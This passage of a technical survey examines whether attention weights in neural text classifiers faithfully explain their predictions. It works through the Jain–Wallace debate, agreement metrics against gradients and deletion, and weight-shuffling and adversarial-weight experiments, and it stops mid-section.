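# Attention scores as explanations of text classifiers: their faithfulness and their use in debugging with human feedback

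## What attention scores are and why they were read as explanations

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as positive or negative for a film review, spam or not spam for an email, or a diagnosis code for a hospital note. Many text classifiers are neural networks, which turn words into lists of numbers and learn from labelled examples how to get from those numbers to a label. They are accurate, but nobody can look through the millions of numbers a network has learned and see why it labelled a particular review negative.

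Many of these networks contain an attention mechanism, a component that gives every word in the text a weight between 0 and 1, so that words with larger weights count for more in the prediction. The network already computes these weights for each prediction, so it is easy to print the text with the heavily weighted words shaded dark. This picture, called a heatmap, appears to show why the model chose its label. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, have disagreed since 2019 over whether it does. The disagreement matters in practice because some debugging tools show people explanations of a model, collect their corrections and use them to update the model. Highlighting a word that the model did not rely on would misdirect the correction.

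### One classifier, step by step

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started the dispute. It used a standard network design, which several of the replies kept. Given a film review of T words, the network first looks up each word in a table of learned vectors called the embedding matrix. At this stage, "good" has the same vector in every sentence.

An encoder, usually a bidirectional LSTM in this literature, then processes the vectors in order. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) goes through the text one word at a time and updates a memory. Learned gates control how much of the old memory it keeps and how much of the new word it adds. The bidirectional version runs one LSTM from left to right and another from right to left, and joins their outputs at each position. This produces a hidden state hₜ for each word t, a vector of m numbers that depends on the neighbouring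 words as well as on word t.

Next the network compares each hidden state with a query vector Q and produces a single raw score eₜ. Two formulas are common:

- additive: eₜ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂Q)
- scaled dot-product: eₜ = (hₜ · Q) / √m

In the additive form, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and v is a learned vector. The tanh function squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, and multiplying by v reduces the result to one number. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced this form in 2014 for machine translation. The dot-product form multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by √m, which keeps long vectors from producing very large scores. It comes from the 2017 paper by Vaswani and colleagues that introduced the transformer. Jain and Wallace tested both forms and got broadly comparable results, so the choice between them matters little to the dispute.

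In question answering, Q is the encoded question. A film review comes with no question, so *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang et al., 2016) uses a context vector learned with the rest of the network. The paper describes this vector as a fixed query meaning "what is the informative word".

A softmax then turns the raw scores into weights:

aₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

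The attention weights aₜ are all positive and sum to 1. Many papers call them attention scores, but Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, reserve that name for the raw number eₜ. They distinguish the two because, in the simplified model they analyse, which has no encoder, a word's raw score is the same in every text, whereas its weight depends on the other words in the text. Whether a weight is large also depends on the text's length. A weight of 0.1 is average in a ten-word text but about eighteen times the average in a 179-word review.

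The last two steps are short. The network adds up the hidden states in proportion to their weights, and an output layer with learned parameters θ converts the sum into a probability:

h = Σₜ aₜhₜ,  ŷ = σ(θ · h)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

### A three-word review

Both the weighted sum and the product with θ only multiply and add, so one can apply θ to each hidden state first and do the weighting afterwards. Write sₜ for θ · hₜ, the push that position t would give towards "positive" or "negative" if it had all the weight. Sun and Lu call this the polarity score of the token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The output becomes

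ŷ = σ(Σₜ aₜsₜ)

Suppose the review is "Dreadful little film", with raw scores of 2.08, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are about 8, 1 and 1, so the weights are a = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Let the contributions be s = (−5, 0, 0). The weighted sum is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = −4, and σ(−4) is about 0.018, so the classifier gives the review a 1.8 per cent chance of being positive.

A heatmap of this review would correctly shade "dreadful" dark, but it would show only a, while the output depends on both a and s. If the first contribution were +5 instead of −5, the probability would rise to 0.982 and the heatmap would stay the same. Attention weights have no sign, so a reader who sees "dreadful" shaded infers the sign of its contribution from the word's meaning.

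### What changes in a transformer

BERT, a transformer language model that Google released in 2018, encodes text with attention instead of an LSTM. In each layer, the network computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position. The scaled dot products of one position's query with every position's key give a row of raw scores, which a softmax turns into weights. The weighted sum of the values is that position's output. Each layer does this several times in parallel with separate learned matrices, and each parallel copy is called a head.

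The smaller of the two original BERT models has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For a text of 20 tokens, it computes 144 square tables of weights, 57,600 numbers in all, while the LSTM classifier computes 20. Anyone who wants a heatmap has to choose which weights to display. BERT places a special classification token in front of every text, and the output layer takes the final vector at that position as input. People therefore usually display that position's row of weights in the last layer, often averaged over the heads.

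That row is less closely tied to the prediction than the attention weights in the LSTM classifier are. Each layer adds a position's earlier vector to the output of attention, so information can bypass the attention weights. By the last layer, every position's vector already contains information mixed in from other positions by eleven earlier layers. The formula with aₜ and sₜ therefore no longer describes the whole computation.

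In *Is Attention Explanation?*, a review of the dispute, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) cite studies of BERT and GPT-2 which found that particular heads track particular grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its direct object. They count this as global explanation, an account of how the model behaves in general. The dispute is mainly about local explanation, an account of why the model gave a particular text its label, which these findings do not provide. They add that few of the papers they reviewed deal with many heads at once.

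### Explanations from inside and outside the prediction

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) groups explanation methods by when they produce the explanation. A self-explaining method produces it while making the prediction. The Naive Bayes classifier, for example, scores each label by multiplying the label's probability by one probability per word, and these factors serve as the explanation. A post-hoc method needs an extra step after training or prediction to produce the explanation. The paper classes attention as self-explaining because the scores already exist when the model makes its prediction.

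Attention is usually compared with post-hoc methods. Gradient methods take the derivative of the output with respect to each input word, which measures how fast the output changes as the word's entry in the input changes. Jain and Wallace hold the attention weights fixed when they compute this derivative, so their gradients reflect only the rest of the network. Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn, reruns the classifier, and records how much the output changes, so it needs no access to the model's internals. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, removes many random combinations of words from a text and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs. The linear model's coefficients serve as word scores for that text only.

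"Dreadful little film" is simple enough to work through by hand. Assume that each hidden state depends linearly on its own word and on no other. The figures are then:

| Word | Attention weight | Gradient (attention fixed) | Change in output after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| dreadful | 0.8 | 0.071 | 0.482 |
| little | 0.1 | 0 | 0.006 |
| film | 0.1 | 0 | 0.006 |

"Dreadful" ranks first in all three columns, but the columns differ on the other two words. Each of these words gets a tenth of the total attention but contributes nothing to the sum, so its gradient is zero. Deletion gives a small figure only indirectly, because removing "little" shifts most of that word's softmax weight to "dreadful", which lowers the output from 0.018 to 0.012. So the methods measure different things even in this example, where the encoder does not mix words.

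The label "self-explaining" means only that the numbers offered as an explanation are computed during prediction, which doesn't show how well they account for the output. The gate values inside the LSTM are also computed during prediction, and few people would offer those as reasons. Naive Bayes gives a complete list of factors that anyone can multiply to recover the score, whereas attention scores leave out sₜ and everything the encoder did to produce it.

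Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a method described as "inherently interpretable" still has to be shown to be so, and should face the same tests as post-hoc methods. Their example is attention, which was given this label before anyone had checked whether it was accurate. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, a survey whose current version includes papers up to 2025, still treat it as a matter of debate whether attention is inherently explainable.

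### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg judge explanations by their faithfulness, which is how accurately they reflect the model's true reasoning process. They separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. A second network that has learned to write human-sounding justifications will score well on plausibility, but its justifications may not be faithful. Conversely, a faithful heatmap of a bad classifier may highlight commas, which readers will find absurd.

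An explanation is dangerous when it is plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also describe an invented system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use it would make better decisions, because highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong predictions, but none of the highlights would show how the model made its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue, among other rules, that a test of faithfulness should not ask people how good the explanation looks or compare it with human-provided labels, which reflect what the model ought to do. A lot of published evidence about attention comes from tests that break one of these rules, but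 it is still good evidence about plausibility.

Faithfulness has no agreed formal definition, so researchers rely on assumptions to test it. Jacovi and Goldberg find three in the literature. The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so if two models make the same predictions but have different heatmaps, that is evidence against the heatmaps. This assumption is hard to accept as it stands, since two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same result. The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The linearity assumption is that some parts of a text matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Heatmaps rely on this assumption, as do tests that delete the highlighted words, but it fails for phrases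 such as "not good", where "not" changes what "good" contributes.

They also object to how people use these assumptions. An explanation short enough to read leaves information out, so for some input it will not match what the model did. Anyone who looks for a counterexample will therefore find one, whatever the method. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

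### Heatmaps before 2019

The first papers to print attention heatmaps did not use this vocabulary. In *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015) trained a network to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. Their heatmaps link "animal" in one sentence to "camel" in the other, and "blue" to "pink" where the difference in colour makes the sentences contradictory. They presented these heatmaps as showing that the network reasons over pairs of words and phrases. They had picked the examples by hand from ten random samples for each model. They also warned, as later users of heatmaps mostly did not, that readers should interpret the weights with care, because the output layer also receives the last hidden state directly and the network need not rely on what attention gathers.

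Yang and colleagues classified whole documents, using one set of attention weights for the words in each sentence and another for the sentences. They stated that attention gives insight into which words and sentences contribute to the decision. To illustrate this, they shaded words in Yelp restaurant reviews by weight, with "delicious" and "amazing" dark and "cocktails" and "pasta" pale. Across the Yelp test set, the weight of "good" clusters near zero in one-star reviews and shifts upwards as the rating rises, while "bad" shows the reverse, which is evidence that the weights respond to context. But compared with a version of the same network that simply averages the hidden states, attention raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points on the six datasets, so the network achieved most of its performance without it.

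*Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) presents a network that reads the summary a hospital writes when a patient leaves intensive care and predicts which of about 8,900 diagnosis and procedure codes apply. The network learns a separate query vector for each code, so each code gets its own attention weights over the document, and the stretch of text with the most weight serves as the explanation for that code. A physician rated how informative these snippets were, alongside snippets from three other methods, without being told which method produced each one. For an aneurysm of an abdominal artery, attention and a plain logistic regression picked the same passage, and the physician judged it informative. For systolic heart failure, the physician rated the regression's snippet highly informative, but not the attention snippet,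 which was about heart valves.

This evaluation is more careful than showing a few shaded reviews, and Mullenbach and colleagues concluded from it that attention identifies meaningful explanations. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, it measures plausibility, because a physician can judge whether a passage supports a diagnosis but cannot tell from the passage alone whether the network used it.

By 2019 it was common to read attention weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace quote a 2016 paper by Li and colleagues for the common view: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". They name half a dozen other works that claim attention is interpretable, and admit in a footnote that one of them had made this claim himself. As far as they knew, no one had formally tested the underlying assumption that the words with high weights are responsible for the output.

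### What counts as an explanation

Part of the dispute that followed is about what "explanation" means. Jain and Wallace want a faithful explanation, one that shows why the model made its prediction. They therefore require that attention weights agree with other measures of word importance, and that different weights lead to different predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that the second requirement presupposes a single correct explanation for each prediction. In their view, attention offers one explanation, and the existence of another does not make it false. They also point to writers who define an explanation as a plausible reconstruction of a decision, whether or not it is faithful. Under that definition, finding different weights that give the same prediction does not rule out attention as an explanation, and only a study with people can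 settle whether it is one. They concede, though, that the second requirement makes sense for anyone who wants to understand how inputs lead to outputs.

Bibal and colleagues show how widely this ambiguity persists in later papers. One group they cite considers the debate premature because nobody has a good definition of explanation or a good way to evaluate one. Another group, Grimsley and colleagues, argues on philosophical grounds that attention weights alone can never give a causal explanation, because the link between the attention layer and the output can't be isolated from the rest of the network. They suggest looking for non-causal explanations. Bibal and colleagues want both faithfulness and plausibility. They note that faithfulness alone is too easy to satisfy, because the network itself would be the most faithful explanation but wouldn't help anyone.

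Someone who wants to repair a classifier needs faithful explanations, because correcting a word that played no part in the prediction does not fix the classifier. But faithfulness is hard to measure. Researchers have generally judged the faithfulness of attention by comparing it with gradients, LIME and similar methods, as if those gave the right answer, but Bibal and colleagues cite work in which those methods also mislead.

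## Do attention weights agree with gradients and word deletion?

Jain and Wallace tested their first requirement, that attention weights agree with other measures of word importance, on seven binary classification datasets. Two contain film reviews, with single sentences of about 19 words in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and whole reviews of about 179 words in IMDB. The other five contain tweets that may mention a drug's side effects, newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, news articles about business or world affairs, and two sets of hospital discharge summaries of roughly 2,000 words, one for diabetes and one for types of anaemia.

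### How the comparison worked

They ranked the words in each test text separately by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out. They ignored the gradient's sign and computed it with the attention weights held fixed, to measure how much the output would move if a word changed slightly but kept the weight shown in the heatmap. One could object that changing a word in the real network also changes the weights. Leave-one-out avoids this because the network recomputes the weights after each deletion.

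They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of words in the text and checks whether both rankings put the same word higher:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Suppose the attention ranking of "a truly dreadful film" is *dreadful, film, truly, a*, and the gradient ranking is *dreadful, truly, film, a*. The two rankings put five of the six word pairs in the same order and one in the opposite order, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

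Tau counts every pair of words equally, whether or not the words matter. If the gradient ranking were *film, truly, a, dreadful*, the one important word would fall from first place to last, and tau would be 0. Tau would also be 0 if the ranking were *dreadful, a, truly, film*, where the important word stays first and only minor words change places.

### What they found

The table gives the mean tau between attention and the other measures. Each cell has one figure for each of the two labels.

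| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM encoder | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.34 / 0.33 |
| IMDB | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| Drug tweets | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.29 / 0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| AG News | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.32 |
| Diabetes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
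| Anaemia | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.42 / 0.44 |

A tau of 0.40 means the two rankings put 70 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For the hockey and baseball posts, the share is only about 55 per cent, although the classifier separates the two sports very well. The leave-one-out figures are about as low as the gradient figures, so holding attention fixed does not explain the weak agreement.

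The correlation also varies widely around its mean on short texts. On SST its standard deviation is about 0.2, and it is statistically significant for fewer than 60 per cent of the sentences. On IMDB the correlation is no stronger, but it is significant for nearly all reviews, mainly because longer texts supply more pairs. Jain and Wallace describe the correlations as modest and acknowledge that how high they should be is subjective.

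### Why the encoder makes the difference

The averaging encoder passes each word's vector through one small layer on its own. Nothing from the neighbouring words enters hₜ, and the network simply takes the attention-weighted average of the results. With the attention weights fixed, the derivative for word t is then

∂ŷ/∂xₜ = ŷ(1 − ŷ) · aₜ · ∂sₜ/∂xₜ

where xₜ is the word's entry in the input and sₜ is its polarity score. The attention weight is itself a factor in the gradient, so some of the high agreement in the averaging column follows from the arithmetic. With a BiLSTM, every hidden state can depend on word t, and the derivative becomes a sum over all positions j:

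∂ŷ/∂xₜ = ŷ(1 − ŷ) · Σⱼ aⱼ · ∂sⱼ/∂xₜ

A word with a tiny attention weight can still have a large gradient, because it can affect the output through the hidden states at other positions. In "Dreadful little film", suppose the encoder carries the negative signal forward, so that the hidden state at "film" holds everything the network took from "dreadful". If the weights are (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and the polarity scores are (0, 0, −5), the output is the same 1.8 per cent as before. The heatmap shades "film", but "dreadful" has the whole gradient of 0.071 and "film" has none.

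Jain and Wallace suspected that each hidden state can mix information from any word in the text. The network computes attention over these hidden states, but the heatmap displays the weights over the original words. If so, the weights may be correct for the hidden states, and the mistake is reading them as weights on words.

### Hospital notes

Attention raised accuracy by less than two points in Yang and colleagues' document classifier, and the weights might agree poorly with other measures only when a network gains so little from attention. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, studied a case where the network depends heavily on attention. They used intensive-care records to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year and which of 25 acute conditions a patient had, and the records of 7,174 patients from Massachusetts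 General Hospital to predict complications after hip or knee surgery. The notes average between 2,600 and 3,900 tokens.

Attention raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.08 to 0.13 on every task. This score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of patients. When predicting death within a year, attention raised it from 0.74 to 0.83. But the mean tau between attention and gradients was 0.24 to 0.49 with the LSTM encoder, compared with 0.55 to 0.89 with the word-by-word encoder. Attention can therefore improve a network's accuracy even when its weights rank words differently from gradients.

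Jain and colleagues repeated the earlier paper's permutation and adversarial experiments, with much the same results. They also fitted a logistic regression to the word counts and replaced the learned attention weights with a softmax over the sizes of its coefficients. With these weights, the trained network's score fell from 0.83 to 0.80 for death within a year and rose from 0.79 to 0.81 for knee surgery. The substitute weights often differed greatly from the learned ones, so a doctor comparing the two heatmaps would often have seen different words highlighted for similar predictions.

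### Is the disagreement only noise?

Most words in a review have little to do with its label, and their order in any ranking may be close to random. Tau gives these words the same weight as the others, so they could lower it even if attention and gradients agree on the words that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this weakness but give two reasons to doubt that it explains their results. First, noise from unimportant words should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, but those two agree with each other better than attention agrees with either, by more than 0.2 on average. The one exception is a dataset of sentence pairs. Second, attention agrees with leave-one-out much better when the model uses the averaging encoder than when it uses the BiLSTM, by about 0.375, although the texts contain the same unimportant words.

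The comparison of encoders is weaker evidence than it seems. With the averaging encoder, each word's attention weight is a factor in its gradient, and a similar calculation shows that the effect of deleting the word also depends on that weight. All three measures therefore tend to rank even unimportant words in the same order. The comparison of gradients with leave-one-out is stronger evidence. These two methods partly agree on the order of the minor words, so that order is not simply random. But someone reading a heatmap looks at the few darkest words, and attention could still agree well with the other measures on those. Jain and Wallace leave this possibility open, and note that one would first have to decide how many words to compare.

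Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, recommend Pearson's correlation over tau, which can be badly misleading. In their invented example, two attribution methods (methods that give each input word an importance score) score the seven words of "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". Both give "great" nearly all the importance, 1.00 and 0.80, but they rank the other six words, which score between 0.01 and 0.06, in opposite orders. The methods order 15 of the 21 pairs of words differently, so tau is −0.43. Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks, is 0.99. On real classifiers, Pearson's correlation also gave higher agreement between attribution methods than tau did. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the average on SST was 0.15 with tau and 0.28 with Pearson's correlation. Some of that difference is only a change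 of scale, because for normally distributed scores, a Pearson correlation of 0.28 corresponds to a tau of about 0.18.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared attention with five attribution methods in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*. Agreement was low when they measured it with Kendall's tau, and they report similar results with Pearson's correlation. Noise in the ranks can therefore explain at most part of the low agreement.

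When only the top words are compared, agreement between methods can depend on how many words are included. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, found this with six attribution methods, none of them based on attention, on a DistilBERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Agreement generally rose as the number of words approached the length of the text, where all methods must agree. They therefore let the number vary, counting a word as highlighted if its score exceeds both neighbours' scores and the average for the text. This helped the two methods that agreed least with the rest, but it raised agreement by at most 0.02 over a fixed list of four words, which is about as many as people marked in these texts.

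### Why not use gradients in the first place?

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) observe that most papers on attention as explanation are concerned with which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that their implied reader is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Input saliency methods, such as gradients, integrated gradients and word deletion, are designed to identify these words. They usually account for the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas attention weights describe one point along the way, after the encoder may have mixed information from different words. Bastings and Filippova ask why researchers who judge attention by its agreement with gradients don't use the gradients instead.

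They also reject convenience as a reason to use attention as an explanation, since a gradient takes one line of code in a standard library and one backward pass through the network. They acknowledge that attention may suit another purpose or another kind of user, and that its role inside a network is worth studying for its own sake.

They also distinguish two meanings of "importance". A plain gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the input changed a little. Multiplying the gradient by the input vector measures saliency, which is how much the word contributed to the output. Jain and Wallace's measure is a form of saliency, because differentiating with respect to a word's entry in the input multiplies the gradient by the word's embedding.

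The argument against attention is strong for its stated purpose, but it doesn't show which saliency method to use instead. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse one, and they list known faults: deleting words produces texts unlike the training data, some methods give unreliable results, and a list of word scores is an explanation only in a narrow sense. The choice matters because the methods often produce different results.

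### The other methods disagree too

Before the 2022 paper, the same group published *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), which compares attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real text. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values with those for a reference input. SHAP divides the output among the words according to what each adds to different combinations of the others. One version approximates this by building on integrated gradients, the other by building on DeepLIFT. For DistilBERT, the group used attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers to estimate how much information from each input token reaches the classification token.

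On the BiLSTM, the attribution methods agreed more with each other (mean tau 0.43) than with attention (0.18). On DistilBERT, they agreed slightly more with attention (0.17) than with each other (0.11). These means exclude pairs in which one method is built on the other. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using agreement to evaluate explanations, because without a known correct ranking, agreement shows only whether two rankings are similar.

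Their conclusion is right for DistilBERT but too cautious for the BiLSTM. LIME removes words and integrated gradients uses differentiation, yet on IMDB they reach a tau of 0.65 with each other and only 0.20 and 0.22 with attention. Because the two methods work so differently, their agreement is some evidence against attention, although they could share an error.

The 2022 paper adds an example in which the average tau across all methods is 0.01, even though nearly all of them highlight the word "technically". It recommends trying several methods and checking which explanations match human intuition. This tests plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against using to judge faithfulness. The 2021 paper recommended diagnostic tests of each method, which suit a developer better.

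Researchers also differ over what disagreement between methods means. Jukić and colleagues hold that a trained model has one true ranking of the words, so when two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. Neely and colleagues doubt that a single ideal ranking exists, because any ranking captures only a small part of what the model does. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, argue that many methods disagree because they calculate different quantities. Their example is the function 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ, which rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. A plain gradient therefore makes x look almost irrelevant, while integrated gradients attributes the whole rise to it. Both results are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of small changes to the present input and integrated gradients measures the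 total change in output from a blank input.

On this view, a disagreement indicates a fault only if the methods use the same output, the same way of removing a word and the same reference input. Sarpong and Commey also report a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have every property on a short list of desirable ones. They consider the dispute over attention unsettled and think attention gives at best a partial account of which inputs mattered.

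Some of the disagreement comes from biases in the methods, not only from the different questions they answer. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. In one dataset the tokens were only commas and full stops. No position or token carried any information about the label, so over many texts the top-ranked token should have fallen evenly across positions. But plain gradients on ModernBERT strongly favoured the first position, while integrated gradients spread more evenly over positions but favoured full stops over commas. Part of such a bias may come from the model, but the methods differed on the same model, so some of it must come from the methods. The method that differed most from the others was also the most biased, on both the artificial data and real sentences,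 so low agreement with other methods can be a warning that a method is biased.

Jukić and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the same mixing of words that makes attention differ from gradients. They trained BiLSTM classifiers with a penalty that kept each hidden state close to its own word's embedding. The average Pearson correlation between attribution methods rose from 0.65 to 0.86 on SST and from 0.72 to 0.80 on IMDB, with little loss of accuracy. They were surprised to find that the methods agreed less on texts the model learned easily than on ambiguous ones. They suggest that an easy text contains many sufficient clues, so small changes barely affect the output and gradients provide little information.

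*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reports that purely attention-based explanations of transformers still perform notably worse than a method that combines attention, gradients and SHAP's way of sharing credit. In a few sample sentences, raw attention weights also correlated weakly and inconsistently with the joint contributions of pairs of words.

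### Measuring information instead of gradients

If the problem lies in the step from words to hidden states, we can skip that step and test whether attention gives more weight to the hidden states that matter. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) did this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information between a hidden state and the model's output is zero if the hidden state reveals nothing about the output.

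They ranked the positions in each test text by attention weight, then gathered the top-ranked hidden states from all texts into one group, the second-ranked into another, and so on. They divided each group into 50 to 200 clusters and estimated the mutual information between cluster and output. Finally, they compared the groups' ranking by attention with their ranking by mutual information, using a version of tau that penalizes mistakes near the top more heavily.

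Most of the datasets were ones Jain and Wallace had used, but the agreement was far higher. Averaged over datasets and encoders, tau was 0.80 for additive attention and 0.74 for "deep" attention, which computes the raw scores with several layers. It was only 0.45 for a version of dot-product attention, although Jain and Wallace had found little difference between the additive and dot-product forms. Tau was highest, at 0.92, for a BiLSTM with additive attention, the same design whose weights had earlier agreed poorly with gradients.

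Wen and colleagues tested whether the attention layer or the encoder was responsible for the agreement by freezing the hidden states and retraining the attention layer from scratch. The agreement stayed as high or rose slightly. When they fixed the attention weights and retrained the rest of the model, the agreement fell on every dataset, by 0.16 on IMDB and 1.32 on 20 Newsgroups. So the attention layer learns to give more weight to informative hidden states. It does so less reliably when the weights are nearly equal, so small differences in shading deserve little trust. Replacing the softmax with a function that spreads the weights further apart kept or raised the agreement in 85 of 99 models.

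But a tau of 0.92 describes averages over a whole test set. Hidden states ranked first by attention tend to carry more information than those ranked tenth, but the top-ranked position in a particular review can still be a poor guide to that review's prediction. Wen and colleagues also trained second models to give nearly the same predictions as the originals with very different attention weights. On AG News the two sets of weights differed almost as much as two distributions can, yet tau fell by only 0.05. Two heatmaps can thus highlight almost entirely different words and both score well, because each model's weights track the information in its own hidden states. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not connected those states to the input words. In the example of "Dreadful little film", the large weight on "film" would score well because the hidden state there is the informative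 one, but a developer reading the heatmap would still look for the fault in the wrong word.

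## What happens when the weights of a trained model are changed

Comparing attention with gradients is an indirect test, because nobody knows the correct ranking of the words. A more direct test is to overwrite the attention weights of a trained classifier and check whether its prediction changes. Jain and Wallace did this to test their second requirement, that different weights should lead to different predictions. They argue that if two heatmaps shade different words but the output is the same, a reader cannot learn from either one which words were responsible for it.

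### Measuring the change

Total variation distance (TVD) measures how far the output moves. It adds up the changes in the probabilities of all the labels and halves the result:

TVD(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = ½ Σᵢ |ŷ₁ᵢ − ŷ₂ᵢ|

With only two labels, one gains exactly what the other loses, so TVD is simply the change in the probability of "positive".

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of attention weights are. It compares each set, a and b, with their average, m = (a + b)/2:

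JSD(a, b) = ½ Σₜ aₜ ln(aₜ/mₜ) + ½ Σₜ bₜ ln(bₜ/mₜ)

JSD is 0 for identical weights. It reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when no word has any weight in both sets. For "Dreadful little film", changing the weights from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) gives a JSD of 0.31.

### Shuffling the weights

For each test text, Jain and Wallace ran the encoder once and kept its hidden states. They then randomly shuffled the attention weights across positions 100 times, each time passing the new weighted sum of hidden states to the output layer. For each text, they took the median total variation distance (TVD) between the new outputs and the original.

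How much the output moves depends on the polarity scores. When new weights b replace the old weights a, the sum inside the sigmoid changes by

Σₜ (bₜ − aₜ)sₜ

Suppose that all the evidence in "Dreadful little film" is at the first position, so that s = (−5, 0, 0). Moving the weight of 0.8 to "little" or "film" leaves "dreadful" with 0.1. The sum goes from −4 to −0.5, and the probability of a positive review rises from 0.018 to about 0.38. If the encoder has instead spread the evidence over the whole text, so that s = (−4, −4, −4), the original probability is still 0.018. But any weights that add up to 1 then give a sum of −4, so shuffling them can't change the output.

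When a classifier is confident, a large change in the sum may also barely change the output, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at its ends. If the sum goes from −8 to −4, the classifier loses half its evidence, but the probability rises only from 0.0003 to 0.018. A small TVD therefore doesn't always mean that the weights made little difference inside the network.

In Jain and Wallace's opening example, a reviewer calls a film a waste of time. The BiLSTM gives the review a 1 per cent chance of being positive, and the heatmap highlights "waste". Shuffling the attention weights changes the output by a median of 0.006. The change was also small for many other texts, including some in which a single word held most of the weight.

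Hospital notes that carried the diabetes code were an exception, because shuffling the weights changed their predictions considerably. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these notes identify the disease almost with certainty, and that the predicted probability drops when those words lose their weight. That would resemble the case where s = (−5, 0, 0), with the sign reversed.

### Searching for different weights

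Shuffling shows the effect of typical alternative weights. Jain and Wallace also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged, which they call adversarial attention. For each text, an optimiser looked for several sets of weights that were as far as possible in JSD from the original weights and from each other, with a heavy penalty whenever the output moved by more than 0.01 in TVD. They allowed 0.05 for question answering, because small changes spread over many possible answers add up.

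In the three-word review with s = (−5, 0, 0), such a search would fail. To keep the output within 0.01 of 0.018, "dreadful" must receive between 0.71 and 0.96 of the attention weight, so it stays the darkest word in every permitted heatmap. With s = (−4, −4, −4), the search could put all the weight on "film" without changing the output, giving a JSD of 0.53.

On real texts, the search often found weights with a JSD close to the maximum of 0.69. For the review of the wasted evening, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace found only a weak tendency for adversarial weights to be rarer when one word dominated the original heatmap. Notes with the diabetes code were again the exception. Their permitted alternatives stayed close to the original weights, whereas the search found very different weights for notes without the code.

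### Removing hidden states

The weights may still rank the hidden states correctly even when a heatmap points to the wrong word. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only this weaker claim, that the items with the highest weights matter most to the layers after the attention layer.

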